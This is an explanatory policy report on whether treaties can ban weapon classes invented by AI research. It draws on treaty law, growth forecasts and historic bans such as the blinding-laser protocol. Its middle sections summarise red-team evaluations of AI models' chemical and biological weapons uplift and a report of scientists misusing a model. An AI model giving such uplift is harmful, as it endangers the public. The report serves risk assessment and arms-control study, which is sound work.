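# Whether preventive bans could cover weapon classes invented by AI systems

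## The question, the argument and four test cases

A preventive ban is a legal prohibition of a weapon that states agree on before any of them has fielded it. Most weapons law developed after armies had already used a new weapon and governments then argued about whether to forbid it. The International Court of Justice (1996), the main court of the United Nations, reviewed that history in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. As new means of combat appeared, states prohibited or limited specific ones, first expanding bullets and asphyxiating gases, then bacteriological weapons, and much later certain mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons.

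Preventive bans are rarer, but they exist. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, defines preventive arms control as covering technologies or systems that armed forces have not yet introduced, and he finds preventive elements in ten treaties. Several of the ten were only partly preventive, since they dealt with weapons that already existed. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes closer to a purely preventive ban. Altmann concedes that these partial successes did not significantly slow the general race for better weapons.

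The people who drafted the laser protocol knew what a blinding laser was. It is much less clear that a ban can cover a weapon nobody has yet conceived. That problem becomes pressing if AI systems come to do most of the intellectual work of weapons research and design, which this report calls automated weapons research. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for restraint before a technology is militarized. They also think AI fits poorly with the older model of arms control, in which states limit capabilities they can define and monitor.

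### How a treaty comes to bind a state

No world government can impose a ban on weapons, so states have to agree to one, usually by treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Governments negotiate a text and adopt it by the consent of every state that took part. At an international conference, adoption instead takes a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule.

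The next step is signature. A signature can bind a state outright if the treaty allows it, but major arms treaties usually also require ratification, the later act by which a state confirms its consent to the other parties, often after a vote in its parliament. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state can end this interim duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

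Entry into force is a separate event, and the treaty binds its parties from that day. Treaties usually set their own condition for it, such as a certain number of ratifications. If a treaty sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. The Vienna Convention, adopted in May 1969, entered into force in January 1980.

Several rules of treaty law matter a great deal for weapons that do not exist yet. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, unless the rule has also become binding as custom (law that grows out of the consistent practice of states). A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, as long as the treaty does not forbid this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties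 that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a new weapon falls outside the wording of an old ban and most parties want to include it, they have to negotiate again and get each party's consent separately, and any party that refuses keeps its old, narrower obligations.

A weapon that no treaty covers is permitted by default. The International Court of Justice found no rule requiring specific authorization for a weapon to be legal; when states want a weapon to be illegal, they prohibit it. States that defended this freedom relied on two earlier rulings. In the *Lotus* case, the Court's predecessor had held that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed, and in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the Court had found that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. Other states replied that the *Lotus* ruling did not fit the circumstances and that the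 *Nicaragua* passage concerned the possession of arms, not their use. The Court did not need to settle the disagreement, because even the nuclear-armed states before it accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted them.

Humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, limits this freedom. It forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court held that these principles apply to all weapons, including "those of the future". It also relied on the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899, under which the principles of humanity still protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

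These principles apply to an invention as soon as it appears, without any negotiation between states. But they govern only the threat and use of weapons, so they don't cover a laboratory that designs one. They also leave room for argument. In the same proceedings, the United Kingdom argued that civilian casualties from nuclear weapons would vary widely with the circumstances, citing the use of a low-yield weapon against warships on the high seas. A specific ban on a weapon rules out that kind of argument, and it can apply long before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

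### From research to use

How much earlier depends on which stage the ban covers. Researchers look for an effect that could do harm. Designers then work out a device or agent that produces it reliably, testers check whether it works, factories make it in quantity, armed forces deploy it, and someone uses it. States have written bans for nearly all these stages.

| Stage | A treaty that applies there |
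|---|---|
| Research | None of the treaties below bans research as such |
| Design and other development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972); Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
| Testing | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| Production and possession | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), for states without nuclear weapons; both conventions named under design |
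| Deployment | Outer Space Treaty (1967) and Seabed Treaty (1971), which keep nuclear weapons out of particular places |
| Use | Geneva Protocol (1925), for gas and bacteriological weapons; Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) |

The earliest activity these treaties ban is developing a weapon, but neither the biological nor the chemical convention defines when research becomes development. States have reasons not to restrict research, since much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same toxicology, for example, can lead to a safer pesticide or to a weapon.

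A ban on late stages leaves the earlier ones legal. The Geneva Protocol outlawed the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could keep making and storing them until the conventions of 1972 and 1993 took effect. A ban on early stages prevents more, but inspectors have less to look at. Satellites can photograph a missile site and seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a design may leave no evidence except files.

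Automated research would make this trade-off more severe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to most accelerate fields that advance by reasoning and simulation, and to least accelerate those that depend on slow or expensive experiments. If they are right, AI would mainly speed up design, which bans are least able to control.

### The pessimistic argument

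One might conclude from this that preventive bans cannot cover weapons invented by AI systems. The argument has four premises.

1. Automated weapons research could produce new weapon classes quickly. (A weapon class is a group of weapons that share a way of causing harm, such as nerve agents.)
2. A ban must describe what it bans.
3. Treaties take years.
4. Design in software is hard to observe and easy to copy.

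Therefore bans will arrive too late or miss their object.

On these premises, AI systems invent weapons faster than states can agree on treaties, so a ban that waits for a weapon to appear comes late. Drafters could avoid the delay by writing the ban early, but they would then have to describe a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and their wording may not cover the one that eventually appears. Even a timely, well-drafted ban achieves little if nobody can detect a breach before the design has spread.

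The premise about speed is a forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the twentieth century were replayed at that rate, they write, the first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, rather than more than six years. The premise might not hold if progress is slower, either because experiments and factories slow it or because states limit what AI systems may do in weapons design.

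A ban must describe what it prohibits, which is a serious obstacle to banning weapons that have not been invented. Altmann sets out a procedure for assessing a military technology before anyone fields it. The procedure begins with technical questions about what properties the technology would have, how a weapon's effect would propagate, and what it would do to a target. The analyst proposes limits only at the end. Nobody can answer those technical questions about a weapon that nobody has thought of.

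Even a technology in daily use can be hard to define. In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* ("preventive arms control"), Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler asked whether states could build regimes for cyberwar and robotics as the United States and the Soviet Union once did for missile defence. They concluded that a ban on specific information technologies is hardly achievable, because "cyberweapons" are hard to define and their use is hard to verify. A ban can avoid the definition problem by describing something other than the technology, for example the harm a weapon causes or, as in the general purpose criterion of the chemical and biological conventions, the purpose for which someone holds an agent.

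Treaty-making is slow partly because of the rules on ratification and amendment, and partly because of the people involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that faster technology does not speed up human deliberation or the calendars of institutions. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Shaw and colleagues add that diplomacy by consensus can discourage timely action on emerging technologies. States might avoid these delays by agreeing on a broad ban before any particular invention, or by including in a treaty a quick procedure for extending it.

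The premise about software contains two separate worries, one about detection and the other about copying. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI could allow deadly biological capabilities to emerge before anyone can confidently say that a weapons programme exists. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks an effective verification mechanism, meaning a way to gather facts about what its parties do and judge whether they are meeting their obligations. Copying is a problem because inspectors can watch a stockpile burn, but they can't be sure that a deleted file was the last copy. A ban could avoid both worries by covering the transfer of designs or the later, physical stages instead of the act of design.

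Some of these premises are more secure than others. The need for a description is close to a point of logic, although it leaves open what the description has to mention. The claim that treaties are slow rests on the historical record, which states could in principle improve on. The claim about speed could be false, either for all weapons or only for some kinds. The difficulty of observing software does not apply to factories.

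The argument is favorable to bans in one respect, because it does not consider whether states would want them. Altmann stresses that military technology can be restricted only through voluntary agreement among governments, each of which arms for its own security and thereby makes the others feel less secure. A state may refuse to give up a weapon because it cannot yet tell what the weapon would be worth.

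### Four test cases

The argument is easier to judge against particular weapons than in the abstract. The four below are hypothetical and differ in how far they depart from what existing law covers.

The unlisted chemical is a new toxic substance unlike any on the lists governments use to control dangerous chemicals. It harms people by poisoning them, as older chemical weapons do.

The self-replicating agent multiplies after release and has no counterpart in nature. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the similar possibility of rapidly self-replicating machines without natural pathogens or predators. The agent may or may not count as a biological weapon, depending on how broadly "biological" is interpreted.

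The drone swarm is a very large number of insect-sized armed drones that find and attack targets without a human operator. Engineers have already built winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Most of the parts have ordinary civilian uses, but the size, number and coordination of the drones are new.

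The new-effect device injures people or destroys equipment through a physical effect that no weapon has ever used. Nobody can describe it more precisely in advance, and it represents any weapon that the drafters of a ban fail to foresee.

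## What counts as a new weapon class, and whether AI research could produce one

Of the four test cases, only the new-effect device is certain to be a new weapon class, because it causes harm in a new way. The others are new in a weaker sense. An invention can be a better version of a known weapon, a new combination of known parts, or a new way of causing harm, and each kind poses a different problem for the drafters of a ban.

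### Three grades of novelty

An improved version of an existing weapon does the same thing more cheaply, reliably or lethally. A chemical weapon made with an unlisted substance belongs in this category, because only the substance is new. If a treaty bans substances by name, a chemist can evade it by changing the substance, and officials then have no rule to apply, even if they know exactly what kind of weapon it is. The remedy is at least easy to state, since the parties can extend the list or replace it with a broader description.

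The drone swarm is a new combination of existing parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the ingredients of one insect-sized drone as a radio receiver, control circuitry, a battery, actuators (the parts that produce movement) and a payload. States could hardly ban such parts without disrupting a great deal of civilian industry, so a ban has to describe the arrangement, including how many drones there are, how small they are and how much they do without an operator. These are all matters of degree, so a manufacturer can build a swarm that falls just outside whatever limits the drafters set. Whether existing law prohibits a swarm also depends on its payload. The chemical and biological conventions would prohibit a swarm that carried poison or a pathogen, but they do not apply to the same swarm carrying explosives.

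A new way of causing harm is difficult to ban even before drafting begins, because there is no existing list to extend and inspectors don't know what to look for. A ban would have to be general enough to cover an effect its drafters never imagined, but not so general that it outlawed medical scanners or factory equipment that uses the same physics.

An invention's grade depends partly on how specifically one describes harm. Suppose a chemical attacked the body by a route that no earlier weapon had used. It would be a new class under a treaty on nerve agents, but just another poison under one on toxic chemicals. Novelty therefore depends on a ban's wording, and fewer weapons count as new under a broad treaty than under a narrow one.

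The self-replicating agent is hard to classify for the same reason. If it spreads between people and makes them ill, it does what germs do and counts as a better version of a germ weapon, however strange its construction. If it does damage in a way that no germ does, it counts as a new class.

A weapon's novelty is a poor measure of its danger. An improved pathogen could kill far more people than a device with an entirely new effect. One danger that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse is a much larger stock of nuclear weapons, which requires no invention.

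### A century of research in ten years

How quickly AI systems could produce any of these depends first on how much research they could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade starts by comparing the growth of AI and human research effort. When they wrote in early 2025, developers were increasing the computation used to train their largest models about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three a year, and the capacity to run trained models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends imply that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

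This difference matters little while AI systems do a small share of the world's research. Once they do as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one, with their compressed century beginning only afterward.

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, for two reasons. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones cost more. People who work in parallel also duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a formula from growth economics:

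growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (0.75) represents duplicated research, and β (2.4) represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With these values, the current 4% annual growth in the number of researchers produces technological growth of 1.25% a year.

To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then keep growing by 40% a year, because ideas become harder to find ten times as fast. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put the required increase at 600-fold or more, and use the rounder figure of 1,000-fold in their summary.

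One inventory of the century from 1925 to 2025 includes assault rifles, jet aircraft, stealth technology, biological and chemical weapons, unmanned drones and the atomic bomb. Most of these were better versions or new combinations of existing technology, and armies had used gas before 1925. Only the atomic bomb plainly introduced a new way of causing harm, though the blinding laser, which the inventory omits, might also count. If the next century's worth of research resembled the last, it would produce many improved weapons and perhaps a handful of new classes. This is weak evidence, since AI systems might search where people have not, but even a handful of new classes in a decade would be far more than treaty negotiators are used to.

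MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of possible destructive technologies has a similar balance. New bioweapons would mostly be better versions of existing weapons, drone swarms are a new combination of existing technologies, and huge nuclear arsenals add only quantity. The remaining entry is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. It is a means of production rather than a weapon, but they think it could make everything else on the list and some things without precedent, such as non-biological viruses. They also expect technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated, which is as close as such a list can come to including the new-effect device.

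### Materials, tests and factories

The obvious objection is that turning a design into a weapon takes physical work. Somebody has to obtain materials, build a prototype, find out why it fails, try again, and then set up production. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster does not speed up chemical reactions or field tests by the same factor.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this and allow for it by multiplying the research effort required by ten, from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. A second version of their formula gives this allowance some support. In that version, thinking makes up 70% of the input to research (labour's share of American research spending), and physical labour and equipment make up the rest. If the physical part does not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times larger and its later growth 43% faster. Over a decade, those two changes raise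 the requirement about twelvefold, close to the tenfold allowance.

| | Increase in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed, counting thinking alone | about 1,000-fold |
| Needed, allowing for experiments and equipment | about 10,000-fold |
| Projected, conservative case | about 10 million-fold |
| Projected, aggressive case | about 100 trillion-fold |

Elsewhere in the paper they put the conservative projection at ten billion, but even the lower figure exceeds the requirement a thousand times over.

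They also argue that the need for physical experiments would limit research less. In fields such as synthetic biology, materials science and robotics, good simulations could often replace experiments. Where they could not, AI systems could reuse existing data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative experiments. People, and later robots, would run more of these experiments in parallel.

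Simulations apply what scientists already know about how matter behaves, so they suit improving a known weapon or coordinating a swarm. They are less obviously useful for finding an effect that no one has observed, because there are no data about it to reuse. Theory can sometimes predict such an effect without new data. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Einstein, who did not reach general relativity just by accumulating measurements. But even with a correct theory, a physicist still has to build a working device.

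They also defend their forecast by pointing out that it concerns average progress, so mathematics, software and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it makes the forecast a weaker premise about weapons, because a high average driven by mathematics would do little for a state hoping for a new physical effect.

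If many experiments must be done in sequence, additional researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model of this, in which a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for the compressed century. But the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they admit that with this included, the case "no longer seems clear". Weapons development is often sequential, because each prototype depends on how the previous one failed.

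Machines may take over part of the laboratory work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical convention, asked a group of its scientific advisers to study AI. The group found in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings, but that commercial, modular and remotely operated systems are making wider use likely. Such laboratories depend less on the practical skill chemists acquire at the bench, so they could remove a real obstacle to making the unlisted chemical, which a small team might produce in small amounts.

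Research can't replace the factories needed to build the drone swarm. Because the swarm works only in enormous numbers, forecasts of industrial growth matter more for it than forecasts of scientific progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots able to build more robots and factories could eventually double industrial output every few years or even months. They concede that this growth would start gradually, because people would have to build the first sophisticated robots.

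### Assistance with known weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is about systems that can replace human researchers. Evidence about existing systems is more limited, and most of it is about assistance, or help with things experts already know how to do. Invention would mean producing a weapon, or the idea for one, that the experts did not have.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, outperform experts on written tests about laboratory procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined whether that ability carries over to physical work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were brief. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with either AI models or the internet alone. They then attempted tasks that together resembled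 producing a virus.

About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The researchers had registered the trial and its analysis in advance, which makes selective reporting unlikely. But they used models from mid-2025, and the result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. The trial also did not test invention, since the participants were learning an established procedure.

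The OPCW group looked at design as well as laboratory work. It asked what AI makes possible that was not possible before, according to a presentation by the OPCW (2026). Its main findings concern speed and access. AI models already help chemists find ways of making a compound and predict its properties, including its toxicity. The group warned that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also thought they could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that are missing from the treaty's lists, so unlisted chemicals are already a practical concern for the organisation. The group set aside speculative and long-term possibilities, so its report has little bearing on new ways of causing harm.

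CBS News also reported, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), that Anthropic, which develops Claude, had blocked scientists who used it in ways that could support biological weapons development. This suggests that trained people may find Claude's help useful, but not that Claude had invented a weapon.

### Evidence of invention

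Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, uses separate thresholds for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons and for developing new ones. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a non-novel weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can do the work of the few experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and judges that it falls short of CB-2.

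Part of the evidence comes from specialists in biological and chemical defence who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. No participant gave it a 4. Participants reported that it reliably recombined and extended published work but seldom offered an idea they didn't already have, and that it returned to the same design however they phrased the request.

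A defensive exercise gave a more impressive result. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had experts, and the plan they rated most innovative came from a team without one. The model had largely made up for the missing expertise. This is still assistance, but it would let many more people attempt original work.

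The tests closest to invention concern biological sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished measurements of how well a set of RNA sequences performed an undisclosed function. Mythos 5.1 had to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that would score higher. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. In a separate test, it was better than a specialised protein model at predicting which modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly.

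These results are unlikely to be recall, since the sequences had never been published. The model produced new sequences and, on the design task, good ones. But people chose the goal, collected the measurements and defined success. Improving a sequence against a given score resembles making a better version of a known weapon much more than discovering a new way to cause harm. Anthropic treats such skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel agents.

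The CB-2 verdict warrants some caution. Anthropic is judging its own product, and MCNAIR points out in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, that the verdict depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Anthropic had called the same judgment much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

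The Next Web also reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the threshold for novel weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model that substantially helps an expert team without replacing anyone could have met the old threshold but does not meet the new one.

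Newer results are similar to the September ones. In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again placed it below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings from the model's system card. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with the classification but doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

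All of this evidence concerns chemistry and biology, where a new agent would most likely poison or infect people as earlier ones have. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without inventing a new weapon class. The evidence on weapons based on new physical effects is only indirect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. If those claims are right, AI systems can already do some original engineering and theory, but neither achievement amounts to finding an unknown effect and turning it into a device.

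One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including weapons development. The company found that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold, but its reasons concern only AI research. The model was not close to replacing Anthropic's own scientists and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of their work. Mowshowitz disputes the same finding for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times faster than it otherwise would. Neither figure measures the pace of weapons research, which could lag well behind AI research wherever progress depends on physical tests.

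## Wording a ban by technology, by effect or by purpose

If AI systems mostly produce new versions of known weapons, as the evidence so far suggests, many of their inventions will fall within the general area of an existing ban. Whether the ban applies will depend on the words its drafters chose long before. Drafters can describe a weapon in three ways. Technology-specific wording identifies it by its substance, mechanism or construction, as in a ban on exploding bullets. Effects-based wording identifies it by the harm it causes, as in a ban on blinding people by any means. Purpose-based wording identifies it by why someone holds it, so a poison that is lawful in a pesticide laboratory can be unlawful in an arsenal.

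Few treaties word their bans by technology, effect or purpose alone. Most are compromises between governments that wanted to stop a type of harm and governments that wanted to keep equipment they already had.

### A weight limit and its preamble

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was the first formal agreement to ban a weapon in war. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, Russian military authorities developed a bullet in 1863 that exploded on contact with a hard surface, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A version modified in 1867 exploded on contact with something soft, such as a human body. Russia then proposed the ban.

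The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines the banned weapon by its technology. The parties renounced, in wars among themselves, "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that explodes or carries inflammable material. The weight limit let armies keep their artillery shells, and anyone with a scale could check whether a projectile was heavy enough to be legal.

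The preamble gives a much broader reason for the ban: the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and an army exceeds that aim if its weapons "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". That describes an effect and could apply to any weapon. But the preamble only explains the ban and doesn't extend it. A bullet that caused equally terrible wounds without exploding would still have been allowed under the ban, even though the same reason applied to it.

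The parties knew that science would produce other weapons, and they reserved the right to reach a further understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up" about future improvements in armament. Until they reached one, any new invention would remain lawful under the declaration. The preamble's prohibition of unnecessary suffering has lasted better than the weight limit, since the ICRC counts it among the declaration's principles that are still valid.

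### Bans on a kind of harm

A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons comes close to pure effects-based wording. It bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. It doesn't mention plastic, glass or any other material, so it would apply to fragments of a material that nobody has made yet.

A ban on an effect can still be narrow. The protocol bans only weapons whose primary effect is to injure with undetectable fragments, so a bomb with a plastic casing that kills mainly by blast stays lawful. The protocol doesn't limit what the fragments are made of, but it covers only this kind of injury, and none of the four hypothetical weapons clearly falls under it.

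The environmental modification convention, opened for signature in 1977, concerns the use of nature as a weapon, for example by causing storms, tsunamis or changes in climate. It applies to any technique that changes the dynamics, composition or structure of the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The ICRC factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: the use must be hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party, and its effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

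The negotiators defined these adjectives in the negotiating record rather than in the treaty, and the definitions apply only to this convention. "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season. "Severe" means significantly disrupting or damaging people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

Nearly the same words can mean something different in another treaty. Additional Protocol I, also of 1977, forbids warfare that causes "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. Because its drafters wrote "and" instead of "or", the damage must meet all three conditions. According to Jarose in *A Sleeping Giant?*, the drafters understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more, and their records place the battlefield destruction in France during the First World War outside the rule.

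States and scholars have also disagreed about which techniques the environmental convention covers. Some drafters had futuristic technology in mind, while others also meant old methods such as destroying forests and diverting rivers. Most scholars have preferred the futuristic reading, under which the convention would cover a scientific technique for triggering a volcanic eruption but not an attack that deliberately started a landslide, even if the damage were the same. One scholar argued that Iraq's destruction of oil wells in the Gulf War fell outside the convention because Iraq was not trying to change the climate. Jarose favours a broader reading. The parties gave this reading some support in 1992, when they agreed that hostile use of herbicides could fall under the convention if it met the threshold.

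The threshold is also a problem for a preventive ban. According to Jarose, a state breaches the convention only when damage occurs, however confidently it was predicted. A state could develop a weather weapon and test it over its own territory without breaking the convention. After an attack, the victim can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, mentions efforts to clarify or remove the threshold in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, but the threshold remains. The parties last held a review conference in 1992. When the UN asked them in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten did.

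### The blinding laser protocol

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons defines its ban by technology, purpose and effect together. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. The ban concerns "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The relevant purpose is the designer's, which may differ from the intentions of the soldier who fires the weapon.

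Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes in detail how the ban came about. She was deputy head of the legal division of the ICRC, which campaigned for the protocol, so her account is informed but not neutral. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, when most governments thought laser weapons for use against soldiers were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the technology, the injuries and the law. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

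Public anger about landmines created the opportunity for a treaty on blinding lasers. It led governments to agree to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol as well. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers. Only the US delegation opposed any protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the US delegate thought the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

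In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect and saw that they would spread quickly. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in favour of a ban. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. The United States also cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

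States accepted the ban partly because they gave up little. Armed forces already relied on lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and the United States called laser systems "absolutely vital" in its new policy. The protocol did not restrict those systems. It banned only a weapon that few armies had made plans for and that their enemies could soon have bought.

The history of the blinding laser ban is only mildly encouraging for bans on weapons that nobody has conceived. Nine years of warnings did not produce a treaty, and governments acted only when they could see a sales leaflet. The ban was also not entirely preventive. Doswald-Beck describes it as the first prohibition since 1868 to precede a weapon's use on the battlefield, but notes that British warships had carried a blinding laser in the early 1980s.

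The ICRC also proposed a much broader rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any future means of blinding people. Several governments that were willing to ban blinding by laser refused to ban blinding weapons without specifying the type. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could be charged with war crimes. As a result, a new device that blinded people without a laser would fall outside the protocol, though the general rule against unnecessary suffering might still prohibit it.

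The negotiators had trouble wording the ban on blinding lasers even though the weapon was already known. The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French delegation understood the phrase to mean "exclusively designed", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to spell out the American meaning, so the text refers to a sole function or one of several. Nobody proposed defining the weapon by its technical characteristics, which the ICRC thought would be extremely difficult and would delay the protocol considerably.

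Delegates also had to decide what counted as blindness. The protocol sets the limit at visual acuity of less than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that such measurements suited the blurred vision of cataract patients, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a figure anyway because they thought they would need one to establish a violation, and one said its weapons designers would need it too.

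The protocol leaves a good deal lawful:

- States may develop, make and keep blinding lasers, although they may not use them or transfer them to anyone. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification.
- They may use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Doswald-Beck points out that any such laser will permanently blind someone who is close enough.
- They may use lasers against optical equipment, and the protocol excuses blindness that results incidentally from a legitimate use. She argues that this does not excuse blinding a soldier through binoculars, since the beam passes through the binoculars harmlessly and injures only the soldier. The text does not settle the point explicitly.

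### The general purpose criterion

The biological and chemical weapons conventions use purpose more broadly. Under their general purpose criterion, an agent is a weapon unless its holder has an acceptable reason for having it.

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain agents (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The words "never in any circumstances" rule out exceptions for self-defence or retaliation, and "develop" extends the ban to work on a weapon that does not exist yet.

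The rule applies to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" and includes no list of diseases. It covers toxins, which are poisons that living things make, "whatever their origin or method of production", so a laboratory copy of a natural poison is covered too. Grammatically, that phrase may refer only to toxins, but the parties removed most of the doubt about other agents at their Sixth Review Conference, where they declared that the convention covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" (United Nations, 2011).

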